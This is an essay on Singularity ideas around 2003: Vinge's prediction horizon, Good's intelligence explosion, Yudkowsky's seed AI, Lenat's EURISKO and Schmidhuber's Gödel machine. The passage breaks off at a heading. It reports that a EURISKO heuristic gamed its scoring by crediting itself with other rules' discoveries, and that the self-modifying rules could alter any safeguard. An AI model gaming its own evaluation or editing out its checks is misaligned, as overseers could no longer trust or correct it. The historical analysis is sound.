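# Singularity thinking around 2003: recursive self-improvement, discontinuity and the limits of prediction

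## What "the Singularity" meant around 2003, and who wrote about it

The technological Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in history that some futurists expect to follow. The idea is that if people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, the machine will produce the next designs, and progress may then move at a speed and in directions that people neither choose nor understand.

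Most of the people who argued about the Singularity around 2003 were transhumanists, meaning they thought people may and should use technology to go beyond the present human limits of mind, body and lifespan. The circle was small, and included a mathematician who wrote science fiction, a well-known inventor, a few philosophers, an economist, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence, and the readers of a couple of mailing lists. They did not all mean the same thing by "Singularity", and they spent much of their debate finding that out.

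### Where the word came from

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to speak of a singularity in anything like this sense, though we know of it only through his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In a 1958 tribute, a year after von Neumann's death, Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept progressing faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, often because its value grows without limit.

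The second ancestor is I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the war. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity, and argued that it would design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Anders Sandberg (2009) opens the history of the concept in *An overview of models of technological singularity* with these two passages. He reads both as describing accelerating technological change that leads rapidly to a state in which the present human condition is in question.

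Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, brought the two together. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The text that people later argued about was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he wrote for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in March 1993. Whole Earth Review published a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity*, the following winter.

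Vinge quoted both von Neumann and Good, but his view differed from theirs. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thought Good had recognized that machine intelligence could run away but had not followed the idea to its more disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

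Two features of Vinge's essay are easily overlooked in the later debate. He listed four routes to the Singularity, not just artificial intelligence: computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He called the route through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification and thought it was very likely the easier one, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He also described the Singularity partly as a problem for novelists. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, could once set their galactic empires millions of years in the future, but now found that careful extrapolation ran into an "opaque wall" rather soon. This probably helps explain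 why the limits of prediction matter so much more in Vinge's version than in Good's.

In 2003 Vinge annotated the essay. The annotated text is reprinted as *Technological Singularity* in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), edited by Max More and Natasha Vita-More. Vinge stood by his original range of dates. He added what he now considered the strongest argument against the whole idea, which was that people might have powerful enough hardware and still fail to organise it into anything superhuman, because they would fail at large software projects. He also distinguished a "hard takeoff", a transition to superhuman control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or more. He had also reread Good's paper and found that Good had already proposed chess teams of a human and a computer, an idea Vinge had put forward himself in 1993.

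Where the annotated version first appeared is harder to establish. The source note in the anthology mentions only the 1993 symposium, and Vinge's own bibliography has no entry for 2003. The most likely source is Whole Earth, the same magazine under a shorter name. In December 2002 the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross told a mailing list that the magazine was devoting an entire issue to the Singularity, he thought the spring 2003 one, and named Vinge among the invited contributors. The issue never came out. According to the blog post *What happened to Whole Earth?*, the magazine closed first, and selected articles from the issue went online as PDF files. The date and the invitation are consistent with Whole Earth being the source, but they don't prove it.

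### The people and the places

Stross was writing to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement that had formed around the philosopher Max More. For most of the 1990s, people who took such ideas seriously found one another there. The list also hosted the most careful discussion of Vinge's essay. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained that conversations on the subject ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one claim for long, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept in particular. Thirteen did, Vinge answered each of them, and anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

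Hanson had invited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, and Good himself, but none of them is among the thirteen commentators whom Vinge answered. Those thirteen were mostly science-fiction writers and transhumanists, so the close examination of the concept came largely from people who already found it interesting. The 2013 anthology reprints a shorter version of the exchange, with eight of the thirteen commentators, as Brin, Broderick and colleagues' *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

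Hanson's attempt to hold everyone to one subject only partly worked. A few days into the open discussion, he wrote that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, and that participants preferred to talk about their own concepts. His complaint is preserved in a reply dated 11 September 1998 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who begins by saying that he does not see the problem.

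Yudkowsky, then a teenager without a university degree, became the most insistent advocate of Good's side. In his contribution to the debate, he argued that the Singularity was both good and close to inevitable. Vinge admitted to "great emotional resonance" with this view but warned against it, because the same combination of claims has driven many successful ideologies, whether or not the claims were true. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which set out to build an AI that could improve itself and to make it friendly to human beings. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Goertzel (2015) discusses Yudkowsky's ideas under that name. Yudkowsky also ran a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling a person's ideas about future technology are.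 The list was for people who were no longer startled by such ideas.

Ray Kurzweil reached a far larger public. He had made his name with reading machines for the blind and music synthesizers, and in 2001 he published the essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns". Its argument, as Sandberg sets it out, is that an evolutionary process uses the more capable methods of one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. As a process such as computation becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself grows. A particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually exhausts its potential, but a different method then takes over and the growth continues. Kurzweil counted biological evolution and technology as successive parts of one such process. On this account, growth that is already under way eventually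 produces machines that surpass people, so those machines are not needed to start it.

John Smart, a futurist, held a related view and founded the Institute for Accelerating Change to promote it. The institute held its first conference at Stanford University in September 2003 and had become the Acceleration Studies Foundation by the next year. Accelerating Change's *What is the "Technological Singularity"?* (2004), written for the second conference, explained the term to newcomers as a kind of phase change, in which new properties emerge under laws that nobody can fully understand beforehand. On this view, the emergence of human consciousness was one such change, and self-aware computers would very likely bring another. The Singularity Institute's much simpler definition, which Sandberg quotes, is "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", with no mention of phase changes,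 speed or what anyone can predict.

### One word, several claims

These definitions differed so much that two people could agree that the Singularity was coming and still disagree about nearly everything that would happen. Several participants noticed this and tried to separate the word's different meanings.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in the year of Hanson's debate, found at least three distinct ideas in the term. The first is verticality, a time when technology develops so fast that a graph of progress turns nearly upright. The second is superintelligence, the creation of minds that far exceed the best human ones. The third is unpredictability, a point beyond which we can foresee almost nothing. Bostrom wrote that Vinge appeared to believe in all three, but that it was unclear whether all three belonged to the definition. If superintelligence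 arrived and progress went vertical, but people had forecast the results fairly well, one could say either that there had been no Singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom granted that this was a purely verbal question, but he raised it because people who leave it open tend to talk past one another.

Sandberg had made a division of his own, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported in the same debate. In the Transcension, human beings change, by augmentation or by moving their minds into computers, into something completely different. The Wall, or prediction horizon, is the date after which we cannot say much about events because they have become too strange for us. The Inflexion Point is the odd one out, since it marks the place where progress begins to slow down. It assumes that technology follows an S-shaped curve. Sandberg later wrote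 out the standard equation for such a curve,

X′(t) = r(K − X(t))X(t),

where X is the amount of knowledge, r a growth rate and K the upper limit of what there is to know. While X is small the bracket stays close to K, and knowledge grows almost exponentially. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, and after that the shrinking bracket holds it back until X levels off just under the limit. Anyone who uses "singularity" for that halfway point is predicting the end of acceleration, where most of the others were predicting more of it than the world had ever seen.

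Vinge took these distinctions in good part. A prediction horizon was indeed some of what he had wanted to convey. He had borrowed the word from general relativity, and through it from mathematics, for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. Verticality he regarded as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. His own position, he said, came down to two points:

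1. If technical progress continues for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence appears to be a plausible eventuality.
2. Once superhuman intelligence exists, it would yield forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than the advances of the past.

This is much less than the 1993 essay claimed. Neither point includes a machine that redesigns itself or a speed for the transition, and "qualitatively less understandable" is weaker than unknowable. In a message Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list on 16 September, Vinge repeated the two points and added that they did not specify or restrict what the world would be like afterwards, though he enjoyed speculating about that as much as anybody.

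In separate replies to the physicist Gregory Benford, to Broderick and to Peter McCluskey, another commentator, Vinge insisted that his Singularity did not imply that anything becomes infinite. In the mid-1990s, the interviewer in Wired's *Singular Visionary* had described the concept to him as the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite. Vinge agreed with McCluskey that this association was probably the greatest weakness of the name. He rather liked McCluskey's alternative, "the transcendence", except that people sometimes connect that word with religion. Sandberg thought the association had done harm, because some critics took the Singularity for a literal mathematical one and dismissed the subject as unphysical.

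Writers continued to distinguish meanings of "the Singularity" after the debate. In the dialogue *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More observed that Vinge had left the exact definition open to interpretation, and he offered three definitions before arguing about any of them. Yudkowsky (2007) made the division that lasted. "Three Major Singularity Schools" distinguished Accelerating Change, with Kurzweil as its leading advocate; the Event Horizon, which Yudkowsky associated with Vinge; and the Intelligence Explosion of Good and Yudkowsky himself. The table shows roughly how these schools correspond to the earlier divisions.

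| What the word refers to | Bostrom, 1998 | Sandberg, 1998 | Yudkowsky, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast or ever faster progress | Verticality | – | Accelerating Change |
| Minds greater than human | Superintelligence | Transcension | Intelligence Explosion |
| A limit to what people can foresee | Unpredictability | Wall | Event Horizon |
| The end of acceleration | – | Inflexion Point | – |

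The terms in the top row match only loosely. Verticality is a period of extreme speed, whereas Kurzweil's accelerating change is a smooth curve that people can extrapolate and that requires no sudden break.

Yudkowsky's main contribution was to separate a modest core claim from a strong one in each school. He wrote that the core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to contradict each other. The strong version of Accelerating Change is that technology follows a curve regular enough for people to predict future capabilities from it. The strong version of Event Horizon is that nobody can know what comes after the first superhuman mind, which would rule out extrapolating the curve past that point. In the strong version of Intelligence Explosion, each improvement in a mind sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction,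 and such a process need not follow a smooth curve. Many people who spoke of "the Singularity" around 2003 shifted from one strong claim to another.

Vinge does not fit neatly into one category. His annotated essay says in one place that superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity and, two pages later, that the essence is the "intellectual runaway", which is Good's idea. Sandberg remarks that even this founding text uses the word in several senses. By 2009 he could list nine from the literature. They included a crisis caused by growing complexity, a shift to a new level of organisation, as when single cells joined into bodies, and progress that literally becomes infinite, which he noted few people, if any, found plausible.

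### The full argument as a chain

The definitions differ in wording, but they share an underlying argument that none of them states in full. Its steps, which come from Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky, are as follows.

1. *Machines can design machines.* Designing a machine is intellectual work. A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work therefore surpasses them at designing machines, including machines of its own kind.
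2. *Each improvement helps the next.* The better machine is also a better designer, so it can produce a successor that is better again. A process in which a system's improvements also make it better at producing further improvements goes by the name of recursive self-improvement.
3. *The rounds get shorter.* A faster and cleverer designer finishes its work sooner. Vinge expected the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still shorter time scale", and Broderick, in *Excerpts from The Spike*, has him answering a sceptic about the first thinking machine by asking, "What do you build five months after that!"
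4. *The change is therefore sudden.* If enough of these shortening rounds fit into a few weeks or days, people who live through them will see a jump from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, with no long stretch in between during which to adjust.
5. *Nobody can foresee the result.* The minds that shape the world after the jump would be greater than the minds trying to predict it. This step can also stand without the two before it, as it does in Vinge's summary of 1998, where the future becomes harder to understand because of who is making it, however long they take.

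## How a machine was supposed to improve itself

### Good's argument in steps

Good made his case for the intelligence explosion in a few sentences of his 1965 paper. The steps of his argument, including one he left unstated, are as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. This is Good's definition.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
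3. So an ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at designing machines.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine. (Good takes this for granted.)
5. The machine is therefore a better designer than its own designers, and can design something better than itself.
6. The same holds for the machine it designs, and for every machine after that. Human intelligence soon falls far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

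The rest of the argument depends on the second premise, even though it sounds like a truism. A machine that beat everyone at chess, law, physics and poetry but was hopeless at designing machines would be astonishing, but it would not start an explosion. A machine that was worse than an average person at nearly everything might start the loop if it was better than any engineer at designing machines of its own kind. So the argument relies on almost nothing in Good's definition except the ability to design machines.

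This is also where the argument could fail. Design may be only partly intellectual. If a new machine also requires factories, or experiments that take time to run, a designer that far surpasses people at the thinking would still have to wait for the rest. Step 5 also needs a further assumption, because a better designer may only reach the same best design sooner, and even if it finds a better one, the next improvement may be harder to find. Good's wording doesn't rule out either possibility.

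### A program that begins below us

Yudkowsky built his plans around a machine that may be good at design while still poor at much else, which he called a seed AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described a program "initially dumber than human" that redesigns itself to become more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. He set out the design at length in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* in 2001. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter not printed until 2007, Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

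The chapter begins by contrasting a seed AI with evolution. Our ancestors had very complex brains long before they had general intelligence. The programmers of a seed AI would instead start with a full set of crude parts that together make a complete but feeble mind, and whatever intelligence this mind had would then help to build the rest. Evolution has no intelligence to help it, and it can't make two changes that are useful together but harmful separately, as programmers routinely do. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. The spare words could specify new amino acids, but reassigning even one of them would break almost everything in the organism unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment.

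Yudkowsky insisted that people would first have to build a general intelligence, however weak, and then do nearly all the work of improving it for a long time. The early AI would work on small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that the programmers supplied.

Its abilities beyond that would depend on how well it understood itself. It would have to know not only what each line of its code does but also what each piece is for, how the pieces make up a thought, and how thoughts make up intelligence. Yudkowsky divided the growth of this understanding into four epochs. He did the same for the kind of improvement the AI could make and for the balance between its work and the programmers' work. The table shows these scales side by side, but he treated them as separate, and an AI could be further along on one than on another. An optimizing compiler, which appears on every scale, translates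 a programmer's code into machine instructions and makes it run faster.

| Epoch | What the AI understands of itself | What its improvements amount to | Who drives progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It can rearrange code without changing the method, like an optimizing compiler | A fixed set of routines, which soon run out of things to improve | The programmers, with no more help than a compiler gives |
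| 2 | It can change a method to fit simple beliefs about what the code is for | Gains that grow steadily only if computing power grows exponentially | The programmers, while the AI improves a handful of parts |
| 3 | It can connect a measure of useful thinking to a particular method, and so invent and test new methods | Many small improvements always in view, but only programmers open up new kinds | The programmers' creativity, though the AI may do much of the work |
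| 4 | It can trace intelligence as a whole down to its own source code | Some improvements make it smarter and bring new kinds into view | Both make the same kind of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time |

Yudkowsky's example for the second epoch is seeing the similarity between two different implementations of a stack, a common way of storing data. In 2002 he considered this beyond any AI that had to work it out on its own, though students now get explanations of such similarities from coding models.

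The scales stop just before the AI catches up with the programmers because, he noted, AI researchers regarded talk of anything further as taboo. He envisioned open-ended self-improvement as the next stage. By the time the AI has made every improvement it can see, they have made it clever enough to see more, and it no longer needs the programmers.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons why such a program would not need human-level ability to get started. First, a compiler has no understanding, but it usually produces better machine code than people do because it is fast and tireless and can do far more work. A somewhat more intelligent program could apply the same kind of effort to designing larger parts. Second, people are not very good programmers. They evolved no sense for code, so they are like a blind painter who puts down one pixel at a time. If the designers gave the AI a "codic modality", a sense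 that perceives the structure of a program as directly as our eyes perceive shapes, it might outdo people at programming while still well below them overall. He added that evolution, given enough time, had produced general intelligence without having any intelligence itself, so the point where improvement starts to sustain itself might be low, though he admitted that nobody had any idea where it was.

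### The advantages of a machine mind

Yudkowsky listed ten advantages that a machine mind might have over an evolved one. He presented them as possible advantages of minds in general, so that readers could consider them separately from whether anyone could build such a mind. He also acknowledged the human brain's advantages. In 2002 it still had far more raw computing power than any supercomputer. Its neurons had built-in support for recognising patterns, its evolution represented more design work than a team of programmers could ever do, and it had a long record of working.

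The sense for code is Yudkowsky's main example of what he calls new sensory modalities. A machine mind could also have better introspection. People can think about their thoughts, but they can't watch a memory form or see how their attention moves, let alone change either. A machine could also blend deliberate and automatic thinking. It might run routine reasoning as a fast, simplified process, or apply deliberate thought to something people do automatically, such as forming a new category. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining the chess champion Garry Kasparov connecting his brain to a computer and writing search programs that feed his intuition about the board.

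Unlike a brain, a program can also gain hardware by moving to a bigger computer. By his figures, the part of the brain most associated with planning grew about sixfold, relative to other primates, over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to us. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, as it was then doing, a sixfold increase takes about 2.6 doublings, or 3.9 years. He granted that intelligence is more software than hardware, but thought that a project with an important result might attract enough money to give its AI hundreds of times more computing power. That is not far from what later happened with large language models. Computers also have other strengths, such as exact arithmetic, a full record of every step, and the ability to save their state without loss. He thought serial speed was important enough to list separately. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second,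 while a chip can take billions of steps one after another in that time, so simple trains of thought might run enormously faster even if difficult ones did not.

He called the next advantage "agglomerativity", meaning that machine minds could share memories and skills directly, or merge into one larger mind. We put many people on a hard problem because we can't make one bigger person. He thought this leads us to overrate teamwork, since one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees, while six humans have a fair advantage over one human.

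A machine mind would also lack traits that once helped our ancestors reproduce but now get in our way. If we could edit ourselves, he wrote, we could turn down our boredom while doing our taxes. A catch-all item on his list covers every good design that evolution couldn't reach through small steps that were each immediately useful.

The first nine items are reasons why a machine mind might be good at redesigning itself, and the last, recursive self-improvement, is what follows if it is.

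### How this differs from learning and from better tools

Machines already learned from experience in 2002, and people had been using tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, so Yudkowsky had to explain what would be new about a seed AI.

In his account of a mind, basic computational subsystems produce talents, and talents combine with acquired expertise to produce skill in particular fields. In ordinary learning, skill feeds back only into expertise. Someone who plays chess well, for example, gets more out of each game and learns more chess. In a seed AI, skill at programming would feed back into the talents, and eventually into the basic subsystems. *LessWrong's Seed AI*, a later wiki entry, makes the same contrast, describing machine-learning programs that became better at their tasks but could not understand or rewrite their own programming.

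Yudkowsky divided any process of improvement into an improver and the material it works on. Human knowledge has grown faster and faster because each discovery makes others easier, but the improver, the human brain, has stayed about the same. He called this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, the material includes the improver, so each gain can make the next round of work more intelligent. He wrote that the history of culture sets no lower limit on a seed AI's progress at the beginning and no upper limit later on. He did not claim that strong self-improvement must be faster than exponential growth.

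Damien Sullivan disagreed that the improver had stayed the same. In the list messages selected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he pointed out that engineers use today's chips to lay out and simulate tomorrow's, which then help with the ones after that. Paper had taken over some of the remembering and computers some of the testing of ideas, which left the brain free to come up with them. He thought the next step was obvious, but he didn't see why it should be explosive rather than merely exponential.

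Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, raised a deeper version of this objection on the SL4 list in 2006. He argued that people had improved intelligence at its core by discovering new ways of thinking, such as the axiomatic method, and passing them on through language. Yudkowsky replied with what he called a cheap shot: "Try thinking your neurons into running at 200MHz instead of 200Hz." He thought that culture teaches us to use our brains but doesn't let us change their inner workings, and that a mind gains more power the deeper the level at which it can change itself. By then he had softened some of his wording. He said only that it should be possible to build some minds that improve themselves strongly, and he called the growth of culture accelerating instead of exponential.

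Baum seems to me partly right. The axiomatic method alone arguably shows this, because a person who learns it becomes better at finding further methods, and so the improver has changed. Yudkowsky's distinction then comes down to a difference in depth, though that difference may still be very large. This makes the seed AI an extreme case of something familiar, rather than the process with no analogue in nature that Yudkowsky described.

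### EURISKO

One program, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, looked like a small seed AI. Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had written an earlier program, AM, in the 1970s. AM began with elementary concepts from set theory and used a couple of hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for interesting new ones. It got as far as prime numbers and then stopped finding good ones. Lenat concluded that its heuristics no longer suited the concepts it had reached, and that it needed to find new heuristics as well. EURISKO, which he described in a 1983 paper of the same name, stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, split into small labelled parts, so one heuristic could alter another, test the result and record its worth.

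EURISKO's most famous success was in a war game. In 1981 Lenat entered a national tournament in which players designed a fleet of spaceships under a fixed budget and a thick book of rules. EURISKO had tested designs in simulated battles night after night, and its fleet won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again. Lenat had regularly weeded out its bad results, though, and he credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. EURISKO also designed computer chips, and Yudkowsky counted both fields among those where it had done at least one thing that no human had done before. He called it the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI".

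A program that can rewrite its own rules can also make them worse. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest value possible, and Lenat at first couldn't see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. The heuristics could change all the code, including any safeguard he might add, so he finally put a small part of it off limits to them.

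*Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), by Lenat and John Seely Brown, gives the best explanation of why progress stalled. AM stored its mathematical concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small, nearly random change often produced another meaningful concept. As the concepts became more complicated, more of the changes produced nonsense. For EURISKO, Lenat found a notation in which small changes to a heuristic usually produced another meaningful one. This suggests that much of the program's ability came from the notation Lenat had supplied. He went on to Cyc, an enormous hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge, because he had come to think that such programs contained too little knowledge to get much further.

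Yudkowsky accepted that Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but he thought AI researchers had dismissed EURISKO as a failed theory when they could have reused it as a tool. He guessed that they left it alone because Lenat had not released the code and nobody could rebuild something so complex in an afternoon.

In his essay for the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have given a 5% chance of a Singularity when Lenat ran EURISKO. He didn't explain the number, but it makes sense given his beliefs, stated in the same essay, that the seed could be far less intelligent than a human and that the final runaway could take a fraction of a second. If nobody knows how clever a program must be before its improvements sustain themselves, the first program to rewrite its own rules of discovery might have been clever enough, and nobody would have had time to step in.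 Even allowing for hindsight, 5% looks much too high. EURISKO needed a person to sort its output and choose its notation, which puts it near the bottom of Yudkowsky's own scales.

### Why should a human-level machine do better than humans?

Unlike most critics of the Singularity, Max More wrote in the 1998 debate that he had no doubt machines would reach human-level intelligence at some point. But he doubted that they would then quickly become much more intelligent.

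Max More granted that a machine could reach what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster. But he argued that speed alone wouldn't produce strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. As Vinge had observed, a very fast dog still can't play chess. Human beings already have human-level intelligence, and even the cognitive scientists among them haven't managed to produce a higher level of it. More saw no reason to expect a machine with the same ability to do better. It might think faster than any one person, but people can divide a problem among themselves. He thought that great improvements in intelligence could take years, decades or even centuries.

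Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called More's objection the best raised in the debate. His attempt to answer it grew into a separate document on how to build a seed AI, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Much of the idea's detail therefore came from answering More.

His main answer was that the human brain doesn't improve itself in the relevant sense. As he saw it, the genes produce a process that optimises itself and then wires up the brain according to a plan the genes have fixed. The finished mind can't revise that plan, so the failure of human minds to improve themselves is weak evidence about a mind that can revise its own. He also argued that a machine that matched people in general ability would be far better than they are at programming, and so would have more than enough skill to improve itself.

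But Yudkowsky partly conceded More's point. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, and he admitted that this level might be a bottleneck for minds of every kind. He then tried to work out when a seed AI would stop improving. Its intelligence depends on its computing power and on how efficiently it uses that power, and a more intelligent program can make itself more efficient.

Suppose the first, crude version needs a hundred times the computing power of a brain. Once it becomes as efficient as a brain, it can run its old intelligence on 1% of the machine and use the other 99% to become more intelligent. If cleverer programmers instead build an AI that reaches human ability on a tenth of a brain's computing power, it has no spare capacity to grow into. If it can't become more efficient than its creators made it, it might stay at the human level for years, until people build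 faster computers. He gave ten years as the upper limit for this delay, but he expected a long bottleneck below the human level, followed by a sharp rise straight past it.

Hanson asked what such conclusions rested on, if not on comparison with other ways in which intelligence has grown. In an exchange that Hanson quoted on 10 September, Yudkowsky replied that he had designed the system and this was how he thought it would work. On 11 September Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could support or challenge the idea of a seed AI without a specific design to argue about. He had a point, but the design was his own and nobody had built it. They also disagreed about how AI progresses. Yudkowsky saw a few big successes among many failures. Hanson, in one of the messages that Finney and colleagues contributed, argued that progress takes many small insights, each of which requires years of reading and experience.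 If Hanson was right, a machine that could read its own code would still have most of the work of improving itself ahead of it.

By 2002 Yudkowsky was conceding less to More. He now argued that it would be too great a coincidence if every path to improvement were blocked at exactly the level of the first species to produce computer scientists. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence can't exceed the human level, but More never said that. He said that improvement would be slow, which doesn't require any such coincidence.

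The most persuasive answer to More is the one Yudkowsky later gave Baum, that people can't edit their own brains. They can't copy them either, but anyone can copy a program exactly and run both copies. A successful change to one machine could therefore spread to all of them at once, while every human cognitive scientist has to start learning from childhood. But a machine that could read all of its own code might still not know what to change, like a brain surgeon with perfect scans and no theory of intelligence. This is roughly what More meant when he wrote that faster thinking would make little difference without better ideas.

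### The loop in practice

The most capable systems of 2026 are not seed AIs, because programmers do not write their intelligence as source code that the systems could read and revise. A company trains a very large neural network on huge amounts of data, and the network stores what it learns in billions of numerical weights, which neither people nor the model can read the way a programmer reads a program. To get a better model, the company usually trains another one. There is still a loop of improvement, but it involves the whole company. The current model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, while people decide what to try.

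This division of labour comes closest to the third epoch on Yudkowsky's scale of who drives progress, in which the AI may do much of the work but depends on the programmers' creativity. It also suggests that "designing machines", which Good treated as one intellectual activity, is several, including writing code, running experiments and deciding which experiments are worth running. A machine could be very good at the first two and still need people for the third, in which case it couldn't design its successor alone.

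## The Gödel machine: self-improvement by proof

The most exact account of self-improvement from this period came from academic machine learning, not the transhumanist groups. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is worth making. He worked at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, and at the Technical University of Munich, and had been studying programs that learn how to learn since his 1987 diploma thesis. He cites Gödel, Turing, Lenat and much work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, but not Good, Vinge or Yudkowsky. He calls Lenat's self-modifying program "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous".

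Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, the text of a lecture, presents Gödel machines as a way of formalising Good's informal remarks about an intelligence explosion. They are named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed statements of arithmetic that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine similarly refers to itself by proving theorems about its own program.

### The design

The machine runs once, for T time steps. Its initial program has two parts that run side by side. One is a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, however poor. The other is a proof searcher. A later rewrite may replace either part.

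The programmers also give the machine a set of axioms. These describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what resources each action uses, which inputs count as rewards, and what the programmers know about the environment. They also include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, and the complete text of the initial program. The program can contain a full description of itself by using a long-known technique for writing software that prints its own source code. The axioms don't have to describe the environment exactly, and may state only that it follows one of a certain set of probability distributions.

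The utility function defines what counts as an improvement. Schmidhuber's standard example is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env],

where s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at the present step t, and E is the expected value. The programmers could choose another formula, such as one for the worst case. Time spent on searching for proofs uses up part of the machine's life, so the formula takes that cost into account.

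The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, whose outputs are proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so an invalid step can't get in. The searcher is looking for a new program together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem. For some time t₁ in the near future, the theorem is

u(state at t₁ with the switch on) > u(state at t₁ with the switch off).

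If the switch is on, the new program takes over at t₁. Otherwise, the old program keeps running and looking for other rewrites. When the machine finds such a proof, it checks that enough time remains before t₁, sets the switch, waits for t₁ to pass and hands over control. The new program can then overwrite everything except a few places reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

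Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is meant to show why a Gödel machine should accept the first rewrite it proves useful, even though it might find a better one later. If the axioms are consistent and the utility function can be written down formally, making that rewrite immediately is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another. If the machine kept its old program, that program would go on searching, so the value of keeping it already includes every rewrite it would find later. If waiting for one of those were better, the target theorem would be false.

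Schmidhuber mentions a world in which the best thing to do is to press a lever over and over. Suppose the machine runs for 1,000 steps in such a world. It can press the lever at most once per step, and it gets one point per press and no points from anything else. Its first problem solver spends 600 steps on preparation before it touches the lever, and no new program can take over in fewer than 10 steps. The axioms include all of this.

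At step 100 the searcher finds a tiny program that only presses the lever and takes the minimum 10 steps to install. If we ignore the time needed to check the proof, the possibilities are as follows.

- If the machine switches, it presses the lever from step 111 to step 1,000 and earns 890 points.
- If it waits, it might find another rewrite as early as step 101, but that one would also need 10 steps to install, so the machine could earn at most 889 points.
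- If it never switches, it earns 400 points.

The target theorem is therefore true and has a short proof. Suppose instead that the searcher would find, at step 101, a program that could take over in 5 steps. Waiting would then yield 894 points, so the target theorem for the slower program would be false, and the machine would keep searching for one more step.

The example also shows that "globally optimal" may be a weak guarantee. If the lever breaks after fifty presses, the machine has still followed a valid proof, but from a false axiom, and it has deleted the searcher that might have found something else to do. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore needs axioms that are true, not just consistent, because consistent axioms can still imply falsehoods. The machine can change its utility function only if the change is an improvement according to the current one, so if the programmers chose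 a bad function, the machine will probably keep it. The theorem also compares a rewrite only with what this particular searcher would have found, and it doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

Good assumed that a better designer would design something better still, but in the lever world the best possible rewrite removes the designer. Schmidhuber noticed this, and wrote that in certain uninteresting environments a machine maximises its reward "by becoming dumb".

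### The cost of proof and the limits of proof

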